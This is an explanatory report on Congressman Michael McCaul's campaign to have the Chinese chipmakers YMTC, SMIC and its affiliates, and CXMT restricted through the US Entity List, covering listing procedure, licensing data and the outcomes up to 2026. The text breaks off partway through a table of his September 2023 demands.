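# Michael McCaul's calls to put YMTC, SMIC's affiliates and CXMT on the US Entity List

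## What the Entity List does and what McCaul could ask for

Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, has pressed the US Commerce Department since 2020 to cut three Chinese chipmakers off from American technology. Commerce added the memory maker YMTC to its Entity List in December 2022, but did only part of what he wanted on the contract chipmaker SMIC and its affiliates. A second memory maker, CXMT, still appeared to be off the list in November 2026.

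YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies) makes NAND flash, the memory that stores files in phones and computers and keeps them when the power is off. SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) is a foundry, which means it makes chips to other companies' designs. These include logic chips, the processors that do the computing. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, ranks SMIC as China's most advanced foundry. CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) makes DRAM, the fast working memory that loses its data without power. It also leads Chinese efforts to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that sits beside AI processors.

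### How a company gets onto the list

The Entity List names foreign parties to which nobody may send items covered by US export rules without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, first published it in February 1997. The list was originally meant to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016). The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity against US national security or foreign policy interests.

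To list a company, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has taken part in such activity, is taking part, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The wording comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022), the rule that listed YMTC. Officials can therefore list a company for what it may do, even if it has broken no export rule. But the facts must concern that company, so general alarm about Chinese industrial policy is not enough.

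How strong the facts must be was disputed. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under President Biden, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2022 that a listing must withstand a lawsuit, and noted that companies had sued and gotten off a Pentagon list. In written questions after the hearing, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) later resent to Commerce, the questioners agreed that the two lists carry different legal risks and pressed him to say what the risk to BIS was. A court had found the Pentagon's evidence against the phone maker Xiaomi too weak, but BIS had not lost a case over listing a Chinese company, according to the questioners' research, and had won two recent ones. That record doesn't settle how strong the evidence must be, since BIS would also win in court if it listed only companies it had strong evidence against.

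The decision belongs to the End-User Review Committee, on which the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy sit, with the Treasury joining where appropriate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure:

1. A member agency sends a proposal to the chair, who comes from Commerce.
2. The chair circulates it, and the agencies vote within 30 days unless they all agree to wait.
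3. A majority is enough to add a company. Removing one, or changing an existing entry, takes a unanimous vote.
4. An agency that dislikes the result can appeal to two higher interagency boards and finally to the President.

The voting rule made McCaul's requests on SMIC harder to grant than his request on CXMT. SMIC had been on the list since late 2020, and he wanted its entry tightened, a change that one agency's objection could block at committee level. Adding CXMT needed only a majority. The 30-day limit starts only when the chair circulates a proposal, so it does not restrict how long the chair can take to circulate one.

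### What a listing restricts

Once a company is on the list, a supplier needs a BIS licence to send it the items its entry covers, whether the company is the buyer, a middleman or the final user. Some entries cover every item under US export rules, and others cover only certain technologies. Most exceptions that let exporters ship without a licence no longer apply.

Each entry also sets a policy for judging licence applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is strong reason to approve. Case-by-case review carries no such presumption, though the July 2022 questions included a complaint that people in practice understood it as a "presumption of approval". According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS clarified in October 2023 that it can still approve individual applications under a presumption of denial. How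 severe a listing is therefore depends on the entry and on how officials handle the applications, which is why McCaul kept asking for licensing data, above all on SMIC and Huawei, whose suppliers got nearly all the licences they sought.

A listing also leaves a gap around subsidiaries. It covers the legal entity it names and that entity's branches, but not a separately incorporated subsidiary or sister company, unless that company acts as a front. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close the gap in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which extends a listing to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed ones. BIS suspended the rule that November for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

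A listing restricts sales to a company but does not by itself ban purchases from it. The Bureau of Industry and Security has no authority over imports, and it says in its guidance that a listing does not prohibit purchases, though it advises care when the goods are of American origin. So an Entity List entry alone would not have barred Apple from buying YMTC's chips, a plan McCaul criticised in 2022.

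Other lawmakers later asked for the two measures separately. In the summer of 2026, the Republican John Moolenaar and the Democrat George Whitesides wanted Commerce to stop US companies from buying chips from firms on the Entity List or the Pentagon's list, and also to add CXMT to the Entity List, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*. The second request implies that CXMT was still not on the Entity List, as the Congressional Research Service had found in September 2025. Its status in November 2026 is less clear. Seyfferth (2026), in *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT*, reported that Senator Tom Cotton wanted CXMT shut out of the US market, but he could have asked for that whether or not CXMT was on the Entity List.

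### Machines made outside the United States

Chip factories also buy equipment from Dutch and Japanese firms such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. The foreign direct product rule extends US licence requirements to certain goods made abroad with US technology or tools. BIS applied a version of it to Huawei in 2020 and now applies other versions to individual Entity List entries through footnotes. In December 2022, BIS applied Footnote 4 to 21 Chinese companies and institutes in the AI chip business. Footnote 5, added in December 2024, covers chipmaking equipment.

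Suppose a Dutch company wants to sell a machine to a Chinese factory whose Entity List entry carries footnote 5. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the company must check four things.

1. **The type of machine.** The rule covers only specified categories of chipmaking equipment and parts.
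2. **The American link.** It exists if the machine is a direct product of certain US technology or software, if a plant that relies on such technology made the machine, or if the machine merely contains a chip from such a plant. BIS presumes that every chip has passed through at least one US tool. A single chip inside the machine is therefore a warning that the rule applies.
3. **Knowledge.** The seller must know, or have reason to know, that the listed factory is a party to the deal or that the machine will go into its equipment.
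4. **The countries involved.** The rule generally exempts shipments from countries in an annex, whose governments belong to multilateral export control regimes and can control such machines themselves. It also covers less equipment when the seller has its headquarters in one of those countries.

If the machine meets the first three conditions and leaves from a country outside the annex, it may need a US licence even if it never enters the United States. The Netherlands is in the annex, so a Dutch company needs the licence only for equipment in category 3B993. A company based in a country outside the annex can need one for a much wider range of machines. If the machine leaves from an exempt country, that country's government generally decides whether to allow the export. Where a US licence is necessary, BIS reviews the application case by case if an equivalent foreign machine does not need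 one, unless the factory's Entity List entry sets another policy.

The exemption relies on allies to impose matching controls, and McCaul thinks that trust was misplaced. In remarks his office published as *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026), he complained that foreign companies were selling Chinese firms the same tools that American companies could not sell them. He was speaking in support of the MATCH Act, a bill by Representative Michael Baumgartner of Washington State. It would give the administration 150 days to get signed agreements from allies and, if they refused, would put US controls on the American intellectual property inside their machines.

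### Other lists with similar effects

American agencies keep several lists of foreign companies, and a company can be on more than one. YMTC and CXMT were both on the Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies that the Pentagon reissued in June 2026, as Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute noted with approval. CXMT was first listed in January 2025, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026), and sued in the summer of 2026 to be removed. The designation blocks defence contracts but not commercial sales, as The Next Web's *Chinese memory maker CXMT sues Pentagon to get off US list* explains, though it may still deter customers.

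The Unverified List is milder than the Entity List, and BIS can add a company to it without finding any wrongdoing. BIS uses it when it cannot complete an end-use check, an inspection to confirm who has American goods and what they do with them. The law firm Diaz Trade Law warns exporters that BIS's policy since October 2022 has been to begin Entity List proceedings if a host government blocks the check for 60 days after the company goes on the Unverified List.

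| List | Agency | Reason for inclusion | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce (BIS), after an interagency vote | Activity, or a significant risk of it, against US security or foreign policy interests | Suppliers need a licence for the items in the entry |
| Unverified List | Commerce (BIS) | BIS could not complete an end-use check | No licence exceptions; a statement for every shipment |
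| Section 1260H list | Pentagon | The Pentagon considers the firm a Chinese military company | No defence contracts |
| Specially Designated Nationals list | Treasury | The firm falls under a sanctions programme | Frozen assets; Americans generally may not deal with the firm |

Only the Treasury's blocking sanctions would generally stop an American company from both selling to a Chinese chipmaker and buying from it. McCaul's requests about the three companies concerned the Entity List instead.

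### McCaul's posts and powers

McCaul was the ranking member, or lead Republican, of the House Foreign Affairs Committee when he wrote to Commerce about export licences in November 2020. He became chairman in January 2023, after Republicans won the House, and held the post until the start of 2025. By April 2026 he was chairman emeritus, an honorary title, and still sat on the committee.

House rules give the House Foreign Affairs Committee jurisdiction over export controls, and in a June 2023 letter to Commerce the committee described itself as the principal overseer of BIS in the House. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also requires BIS to hand over information it obtains under the export rules when the chairman or ranking minority member of the responsible committee asks for it. McCaul therefore had this right in both the minority and the majority.

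McCaul could not add a company to the list himself or submit a proposal to the End-User Review Committee, since only its member agencies can submit one. In August 2021, he and 13 other House Republicans instead asked the committee to consider listing Honor, a phone maker that Huawei had sold to a Chinese state-led consortium. According to press reports the next month, the agencies were split at staff level and likely to send the question to higher officials. Four years later, the Congressional Research Service confirmed that BIS had never listed Honor.

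Information was also slow to arrive, despite the statute. On 13 January 2023, days after becoming chairman, McCaul wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and enclosed a table of six requests he considered unmet.

| Date of request | What it sought | Response by January 2023, in McCaul's account |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2020 | Licensing data on Chinese companies on the Entity List, with regular updates | One set of documents in May 2021, covering only SMIC and Huawei |
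| 18 March 2021 | All licence decisions under SMIC's listing | None |
| 6 August 2021 | Honor's listing, a written reply and a briefing | A letter of just over a page; no briefing by the End-User Review Committee |
| 17 March 2022 | Monthly licence decisions on SMIC, and news of talks with allies | A two-page letter in December 2022, without the data |
| 24 July 2022 | Answers to written questions after Estevez's hearing | None |
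| 1 November 2022 | Documents on the chip controls of October 2022 | A two-page letter and 13 of the private notices by which BIS imposes licence requirements on individual firms |

The table gives one side's view, and some of the requests were very large. The November 2020 letter alone asked for every relevant licence application, every three months, with the parties' names, the value and the decision. But the March 2021 request was narrow and concerned one company, and it had gone unanswered for almost two years.

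As chairman, McCaul could also threaten Commerce with a subpoena. He gave it until 27 January 2023 and warned that the committee would otherwise use "compulsory process". He also announced a 90-day review, partly to decide whether Commerce should keep leading the export control system. He lost the power to make such threats when he stopped being chairman, but he could still introduce bills. One that he took to the committee in April 2026 would write a presumption of denial for sensitive technology into law and give the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department a formal say over the private notices that BIS sends to individual firms.

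## YMTC and Apple's plan to buy its memory chips

On 12 July 2021, McCaul and Senator Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to put YMTC on the Entity List. They estimated that YMTC had about 1 percent of the world market for NAND flash. Commerce listed the company 17 months later, for a reason that McCaul and Hagerty had not raised. By then, Apple had come close to buying YMTC's chips.

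### The letter of July 2021

McCaul and Hagerty began their letter, which is reproduced in full in the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, McCaul Urge Raimondo to Include the CCP's YMTC* (2021), with the company's ownership. YMTC's founders were China's national chip investment fund, a Hubei branch of that fund, an investment company of the Wuhan city government, and Tsinghua Unigroup, which the letter calls a state investment firm. This was good evidence that the state backed YMTC, but many Chinese companies have state owners, and it did not meet the legal test for a listing, which depends on what a company does or may do.

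McCaul and Hagerty based their military argument against YMTC on its parent, Tsinghua Holdings, which had many subsidiaries and affiliates that supplied the Chinese armed forces. They believed these ties had contributed to US decisions to investigate or block the parent's attempts to buy American chip companies such as Micron and Western Digital. But they cited no sale by YMTC to the military and no weapon containing its chips.

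They also pointed out that some YMTC executives had worked at SMIC, and others at an arm of China's industry ministry that provides the military with command and surveillance technology. This is weaker evidence, at least in SMIC's case, because a new chipmaker would naturally recruit from the country's largest foundry. The lawmakers added that the authorities had let YMTC keep its Wuhan factory running during the first coronavirus outbreak, and took this as a sign of the company's importance to the Party.

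The economic argument was the most detailed. Memory makers compete largely on cost, so a company that can ignore losses has a big advantage. McCaul and Hagerty expected YMTC to use its subsidies to flood the market, which would hurt American and allied producers and leave the US government without a secure, trustworthy supply of memory. They wrote that YMTC's market share might rise to 17 percent by 2026, and cited an October 2020 study by the market research firm Yole, which found that YMTC's entry might cost the industry $101 billion in revenue by then. The argument meets the legal test only if damage to the American memory industry counts as a threat to national security.

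Finally, the lawmakers argued that export controls would work. YMTC depended on foreign machines to etch, inspect and clean its chips, and they knew of no supplier in China or elsewhere outside the US that could match them. They therefore recommended a foreign direct product rule alongside the listing. If no such supplier existed, the rule would have added little at first, but it would have stopped foreign toolmakers that use US technology from filling the gap later.

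### Reminders in 2021 and 2022

Commerce did not act on the letter. In October 2021, McCaul led a second letter from the China Task Force, a group of House Republicans. It appears in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *China Task Force Calls on Admin to Crack Down*. The signers complained that Commerce had not listed YMTC or Honor, and mentioned companies that "threaten to destroy the market for memory semiconductor chips". They then made ten recommendations, but listing YMTC was not one of them. The first was to apply the foreign direct product rule to every entity that helps the Chinese military or enables human rights abuses.

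YMTC seems to have been a secondary concern for McCaul at that point. When he criticised the administration for inaction in December 2021, he named SMIC but not YMTC (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul on BIS Moves to Deter CCP*). He raised YMTC again on 25 March 2022, in a letter with seven other House Republicans that was mostly about the state railway manufacturer CRRC. They reminded Raimondo of the July request and added, "You have yet to do so" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2022).

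At the July 2022 hearing, McCaul asked Alan Estevez directly whether YMTC should be on the list. Estevez did not answer yes or no. According to notes in the Coalition for Prosperous America's *House Foreign Affairs Committee Talks China Export Controls, CHIPS Act*, he said of any listing, "I want it to stick." The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) later re-sent written questions that also asked for regular updates on a YMTC investigation.

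### Apple's plan

Reports that Apple might buy YMTC's chips were already circulating in March 2022. On 31 March, Senator Marco Rubio of Florida wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to object (Office of Senator Marco Rubio, 2022). McCaul did not sign the letter.

McCaul's best-known criticism came that September, after a media report that Apple would add YMTC to its suppliers for the iPhone 14. He and Rubio each spoke to the Financial Times, whose article ran as The Irish Times' *US lawmakers warn Apple on using Chinese group's chips in new iPhone*. It was Rubio who said that Apple was "playing with fire" and threatened it with unprecedented federal scrutiny. McCaul made four points:

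- There was "credible evidence" that YMTC was breaking export control laws by selling to Huawei.
- Apple would pass on know-how that would "supercharge" YMTC's capabilities.
- Subsidies would let YMTC undercut its rivals, which could devastate the memory market and give China more control over it.
- Data could not be secure on a chip "made by a CCP national champion".

Apple replied that it did not use YMTC chips in any product but was evaluating them for some iPhones sold in China. It said it was not considering them for phones sold elsewhere, and that it fully encrypted all user data on its NAND chips.

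Encryption is a reasonable answer to the fear that the chip's maker could read a customer's files, but it does not guarantee that the chip will keep working. Limiting the chips to phones sold in China reduces American customers' exposure. Neither measure addresses McCaul's worries about know-how and subsidies, because YMTC would have learned and earned as much from an Apple order wherever the phones were sold. Senators Mark Warner, Marco Rubio, Chuck Schumer and John Cornyn made a similar argument in a letter on 22 September, which asked the Director of National Intelligence to review the risks (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rubio Urge DNI to Review Risk Chinese Chipmaker YMTC Presents*, 2022). McCaul did not sign that letter either.

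Apple had good commercial reasons to go ahead. YMTC's chips were at least 20 percent cheaper than those of its leading rivals, according to Nikkei, cited in Tech Wire Asia's *Apple plans to use chips from China on hold* (2022). MacDailyNews' *Apple freezes plan to use China's YMTC chips amid mounting political pressure* (2022) quotes Nikkei as reporting that Apple had also completed the months-long certification of a YMTC chip with 128 layers of memory cells. Then, in early October, the US government announced broad new controls on chip technology for China and added YMTC to the Unverified List. On 17 October, Reuters' *Apple freezes plans to use China's YMTC chips* (2022) cited Nikkei's report that Apple had put the plan on hold.

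Nikkei's sources blamed geopolitical pressure and criticism from American policymakers, so McCaul probably had some part in the outcome. YMTC was not yet on the Entity List, so the list played no part, except perhaps as a threat.

An Entity List entry would not have barred Apple from buying YMTC's chips, because it restricts only sales to YMTC, but it could have hindered the purchase. A phone maker has to give a chip supplier technical documents, and MacRumors' *Apple Freezes Plan to Buy Memory Chips From China's YMTC* reports that US companies could not share designs or specifications with a firm on the Unverified List without a licence. That overstates the effect of the Unverified List. It better describes the Entity List entry that YMTC received in December, which covers all items under US export rules, including technology. Export controls could therefore address McCaul's complaint about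 know-how, but addressing his worry about data on Chinese chips would have required a limit on purchases.

### The December 2022 rule

The listing took effect on 16 December 2022 and covered YMTC, its Japanese subsidiary and Hefei Core Storage Electronic. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited information that the three "present a risk of diversion" to companies already on the Entity List, including Huawei and the surveillance camera maker Hikvision. Suppliers needed a licence to sell them any item subject to US export rules, and the bureau would review applications under a presumption of denial.

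BIS listed YMTC because it saw a significant risk of the company becoming involved in harmful activity. It did not find that YMTC had broken the law, although McCaul had suggested in September that it had. Nor did it cite any of the letter's arguments about ownership, military suppliers, executives or subsidies. It could have made a military case, since the same rule listed other companies, such as the lithography firm SMEE, for acquiring American goods in support of China's military modernisation. A claim about future risk is easier to defend in court, and Estevez had said in July that he wanted listings to last.

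The rule also restricted YMTC less than the 21 AI chip companies and institutes, because YMTC's entry lacked their footnote 4, which applies a foreign direct product rule. McCaul therefore got the listing and a strict licence policy, but not the foreign direct product rule that he and Hagerty had recommended.

BIS gave no reason for the difference. It may be that AI chip designers often need foreign factories to make their chips, so a rule on foreign-made goods hurts them most, whereas YMTC has its own factories. The October controls also already covered some foreign equipment. According to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, they cut off indirect access to US technology through foreign makers of chips and chipmaking tools. Leaving out the footnote still put McCaul's side at a lasting disadvantage, because adding it later would take a unanimous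 vote.

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the whole package of listings "blatant economic coercion and bullying" and said it threatened global supply chains, Alper (2022) reported for Reuters in *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector*.

### How much McCaul influenced the decision

McCaul asked for YMTC to be listed a year before the Senate's leaders did, but other people did much of the work on Commerce's eventual case, which developed in 2022. In April of that year, reports appeared that the White House and Commerce were investigating whether YMTC had supplied chips to Huawei. Under the foreign direct product rule for Huawei, such sales could break US law even if YMTC made the chips in China.

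On 28 July, seven senators from both parties asked Raimondo to list YMTC. In their letter (Office of Senator Marco Rubio, 2022), they accused YMTC of weakening US sanctions by supplying Huawei. That accusation is much closer to the December rule's reason for listing YMTC than anything in the 2021 letter. Schumer, who signed the letter, led the Senate's Democratic majority and had also raised YMTC with Raimondo in private, so he was better placed than McCaul to influence a Democratic administration. Hagerty signed too, and the senators repeated the warning about $100 billion in lost revenue, which they attributed to a February 2021 report from the contractor SOS International.

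The October controls may have mattered more than any letter. By then the administration had decided to restrict China's access to advanced chipmaking tools in general, so listing YMTC was a smaller step. McCaul called the October rules "a step in the right direction and a long time coming" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Applauds New Export Control Rules for China, Calls for Transparency*.

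McCaul gained some leverage in November, when the Republicans won the House and he was in line to chair the committee that oversees BIS. But so many others wanted the same thing that it would be hard to show this changed the result. The official reason also does not rule out that the economic argument mattered. In August 2022, Li reported in *Tech war* an expert's view that American officials were targeting YMTC because they feared it would push prices down.

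### The forecast for 2026

The prediction about market share was close. In the third quarter of 2026, YMTC shipped 16 percent of the world's NAND, measured by storage capacity, ranking third behind Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Securities Times' *机构：2026年第三季度长江存储NAND闪存比特出货量位居第三 市场份额为16%*. Its shipments had grown by about 50 percent in a year. Yole had later lowered its own forecast to 13 percent by 2027, which YMTC has already passed.

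McCaul and Hagerty did not say whether they meant a share of capacity or of revenue, and YMTC ranked only fifth by revenue. Counterpoint's figure for the second quarter of 2026 also changed, from 14 percent in August (China Economic Review, *China's YMTC takes place among global top three flash-memory suppliers*, 2026) to 16.5 percent in October (Kwon, *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위*, 2026). By either figure, YMTC is many times larger than it was in 2021.

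The predicted damage to the industry has not occurred. Worldwide NAND revenue rose 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and another 70 percent in the second, according to Counterpoint data reported by Kwon (2026) in *中 YMTC 낸드 성장세 거세...日 키옥시아 따라잡고 삼성·하닉 추격*. Quarterly sales therefore more than tripled in half a year. Average prices rose 55 percent in the second quarter. The main reason is demand from AI data centres, whose servers now take 48 percent of all flash, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC breaks into the top three NAND makers for the first time*.

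Nobody can strictly verify the $101 billion figure, because it compares the industry's revenue with what it would have earned had YMTC never entered the market. The senators cited a projection that is easier to test, that YMTC would drag the industry's margins down to minus 38 percent by 2026. In the first quarter of that year, YMTC itself earned CNY33.4 billion (about $5 billion) on revenue of CNY47 billion, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC's high-profile IPO masks three long-term hurdles* (2026), which is a margin of about 71 percent.

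With YMTC's market share only a percentage point below the forecast, it is hard for supporters of the listing to argue that it prevented the glut by holding YMTC back. The forecasters underestimated world demand for memory. If the AI boom fades while YMTC is still adding factories, the oversupply that McCaul feared could still happen.

YMTC's accounts give some support to his claim about subsidies. Its profit in that quarter exceeded its combined earnings from all previous years. The White House estimated in 2021 that YMTC had received about $24 billion in subsidies, so the company apparently built much of its business on state money before it earned much of its own.

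### YMTC since the listing

YMTC kept growing after the listing, but the listing probably changed how the company builds its chips and factories. A NAND chip stores more when it has more layers, and making those layers requires some of the tools that the US has restricted. YMTC's Xtacking design puts the memory cells on one silicon wafer and the control circuits on another, then bonds the two. Kwon reports that this design has helped YMTC add layers with the equipment it already has.

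The company has also turned to Chinese toolmakers. Sobolik reports in *The Trump Administration Strikes a Big Blow to China's Chip Chain* that more than half the equipment in its third Wuhan factory comes from domestic suppliers. In 2021, McCaul and Hagerty wrote that no Chinese firm could provide comparable equipment. Either Chinese firms can now do so or YMTC is using worse machines. Its profits don't show which, because even an inefficient factory can make money in a shortage.

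The controls seem to have held YMTC back. The seven senators wrote in 2022 that a third factory was due by 2025, but YMTC was still building one in June 2026. If this is the same project, restrictions on American tools may be one cause of the delay. YMTC is also weak in the more expensive drives used in data centres, so it ranks lower by revenue than by capacity shipped. It had almost no server business in 2024, and Counterpoint thinks its future depends on whether it can win customers outside China. The listing does not forbid those customers to buy YMTC's chips, but it makes YMTC a riskier supplier, and in July 2026 senators again pressed Apple to avoid its chips.

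YMTC now has other ways to raise money. In August 2026, the Shanghai exchange accepted its application to sell RMB33 billion (about $4.9 billion) of shares, according to TechNode's *NAND maker YMTC's RMB33 billion Shanghai IPO application accepted* (2026). The company plans to spend the proceeds on more capacity and research, and is aiming for 20 percent of the world market. Its ownership has also changed since McCaul and Hagerty described it. Securities Times reports that YMTC's parent company has no controlling shareholder and that its largest shareholder, Hubei Changsheng Development, holds 26.5 percent. Asset managers belonging to China's five big state banks have also invested.

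Supporters of export controls see YMTC's rise as a reason to tighten them. Sobolik called the company a subsidised national champion and wanted Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict the same tools. Sceptics can also cite YMTC's rise. At the July 2022 hearing, Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, complained that whenever the United States refused to export something to China, the Chinese got it somewhere else. The new factory partly supports his point, since YMTC found many of its replacements at home. But if Chinese suppliers provide only a little over half the equipment, YMTC still needs foreign machines for much of the rest, and the MATCH Act's supporters want to cut those off.

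## SMIC and its affiliates

On 21 December 2020, three days after BIS added SMIC to the Entity List, McCaul and Senator Marco Rubio wrote to Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross that the terms of the listing would be "utterly ineffective". Their letter appears in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul and Rubio Call for Strengthening of Entity List Rules for SMIC* (2020). Over the next four years, McCaul repeated the complaint that BIS had listed SMIC but still let suppliers sell it most of what it wanted.

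### The terms of the 2020 listing

BIS added SMIC and ten related companies to the Entity List. It cited China's doctrine of military-civil fusion, under which civilian technology also serves the armed forces, and evidence of dealings between SMIC and the Chinese military industry. Suppliers needed a licence for every item covered by US export rules, and no licence exceptions applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) set a presumption of denial for licence applications involving SMIC and its affiliates only if the items were "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. BIS would review applications for all other items case by case. The same rule set a presumption of denial on all items for sixty other companies, institutes and people.

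Nanometre figures name generations of chipmaking, and a smaller number means a more advanced process. SMIC mostly made older chips in 2020, so the strict policy applied mainly to processes it could not yet carry out. A Commerce official called the limit a "forward-looking technology redline" and said SMIC would need an American tool to reach production at 10 nanometres, according to the trade news service Export Compliance Daily (2020).

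McCaul and Rubio objected to the word "uniquely" because chip factories reuse most of their machines from one generation to the next. They cited public comments by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, that nearly 95 percent of the tools SMIC needed for chips below 10 nanometres could come from older production lines. A machine that makes both 14-nanometre and 7-nanometre chips is not uniquely required for either, so BIS would review it case by case. Handel Jones, an industry analyst, also said that some 14-nanometre tools could make 7-nanometre chips, according to Taiwan News.

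The lawmakers wanted BIS to raise the threshold to 16 nanometres and replace "uniquely required" with "capable of producing". They also asked for a foreign direct product rule covering any chipmaking machine built with or containing American technology. The change to "capable of producing" would have had the largest effect, because it would have brought most of SMIC's equipment under the presumption of denial. American toolmakers would also have lost sales of equipment for making ordinary chips. McCaul and Rubio suspected that Commerce had chosen the weak terms to protect those sales, but their only evidence was the terms and SMIC's statement that the listing would do it no material harm in the short term.

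McCaul and Rubio repeated the requests in a March 2021 letter to Ross's successor, Gina Raimondo. The House Foreign Affairs Committee reproduced the letter in *McCaul, Rubio Call for Strengthening of Entity List Rules for SMIC*. The Dutch company ASML had just announced that it would keep selling SMIC deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. They asked Raimondo to persuade the Dutch government to block the sales.

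A year later, Rubio and McCaul (2022) went further, asking BIS to refuse licences for every item that could produce chips at 16 nanometres and to apply a presumption of denial to everything else. They pointed out that SMIC's sales had grown 39 percent in 2021. But there was a global chip shortage that year, and they also conceded that the listing was hampering SMIC's most advanced work.

### Licences for SMIC and Huawei

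McCaul's best evidence was the Commerce Department's licensing data. Commerce gave it to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in May 2021, and the committee voted in October to publish it at McCaul's request, Deccan Herald reported. The data cover 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021 and appear in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021).

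| Buyer | Licences approved | Share of applications | Approved value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 113 | About 70 percent | More than $61 billion |
| SMIC | 188 | About 90 percent | More than $41 billion |

McCaul later stressed that BIS had denied less than 1 percent of the license applications for SMIC. BIS approved about 90 percent, so it presumably returned most of the others to the exporters without a decision.

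In early 2023 he released a second set of data, this time with the support of the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks. The data covered all Chinese companies on the Entity List from January to March 2022. BIS had approved licences worth more than $23 billion and denied 8 percent of applications, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies*.

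The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied in March 2023 that the list "is not a blacklist" but a tool for assessing individual transactions. BIS also explained, in its *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023), why the value of approved licences differs from the value of goods shipped. A licence generally lasts four years, and the exporter estimates at the start how much it may sell in that time.

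Suppose a toolmaker hopes to sell SMIC $10 million of parts a year. If it applies for a single $40 million licence and BIS approves it in January 2021, the whole $40 million counts towards that month's total, even if SMIC eventually buys only $12 million. Some of the goods may never reach SMIC, because a supplier also needs a licence when a listed company is only a middleman. The $41 billion is therefore the most that suppliers could ship under those licences over several years, not the value of what SMIC received in five months.

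BIS wrote this reply about the 2022 data, but it had made a similar objection to the earlier figures, calling them "an arbitrary snapshot in time", according to Bloomberg (2021).

These points weaken the dollar totals more than they weaken McCaul's case about policy. BIS said approval rates were high partly because exporters seldom apply for licences they expect it to refuse, but exporters had little reason to expect refusal under SMIC's terms. BIS also said that earlier administrations had set the policies for some well-known companies, and that these were "not simply presumptions of denial", which fits SMIC's entry. McCaul thought Estevez should change such policies, but Estevez needed the other agencies' agreement to change an Entity List entry.

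### The chip in Huawei's phone

On 29 August 2023, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. SMIC had passed the 10-nanometre threshold that Commerce set in its 2020 export restrictions on the company, and Huawei had a domestic source of advanced chips.

In 2020 the US stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips because TSMC relied heavily on American equipment, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. If SMIC also used American equipment, it would have needed a licence to make the phone's chip. In December 2024, Representative John Moolenaar, by then chair of the House's China committee, cited a Bloomberg report that SMIC had used two American toolmakers' technology to make it (House Select Committee on the CCP (2024)).

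The chip was weaker evidence that suppliers had broken the rules. CSIS found that SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, and possibly a year earlier, so it had the necessary machines before the US tightened its controls that October. SMIC had no extreme ultraviolet machines, the most advanced kind, so it used older deep ultraviolet machines and exposed the same layer several times to draw finer lines. This bore out McCaul and Rubio's 2020 claim that SMIC could cross the 10-nanometre threshold with tools also used for less advanced chips.

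A phone chip shows that a factory can make that chip, but not how many it can make. SMIC had expected to produce hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month. In December 2024 it was still producing tens of thousands, and CSIS credited the export controls with holding it back.

### The seven demands of September 2023

McCaul and nine other House Republicans sent Estevez a letter with seven demands on 14 September 2023, two weeks after the phone's launch (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023).

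| Demand | What became of it |
|---|---|
| 1. Create a sanctions authority for Chinese companies that flout US technology controls, and use it to put full blocking sanctions on SMIC and Huawei | Not met for SMIC by November 2024, when McCaul noted that it was on a milder Treasury list |
| 2. Bar imports of SMIC's chips, particularly those that threaten national security | Apparently no general ban: in 2026 other lawmakers were still asking Commerce to stop US companies from buying listed firms' chips |
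| 3. Put SMIC, Huawei and all their subsidiaries on the Entity List with a foreign direct product rule | Partly met for SMIC in December 2024; a 2025 rule covering subsidiaries is under suspension |
| 4. Refuse all items to Huawei, its subsidiaries, spin-offs and successors, such as Honor | Not met for Honor, which was still off the Entity List in September 2025 |
| 5. Refuse all items to SMIC and remove all licence exceptions | Largely met in December 2024 through a presumption of denial; the 2020 listing had already ruled out licence exceptions |
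| 6. Revoke all existing licences for SMIC and Huawei | Not fully met for SMIC by November 2024, when McCaul asked BIS to pause its existing licences |
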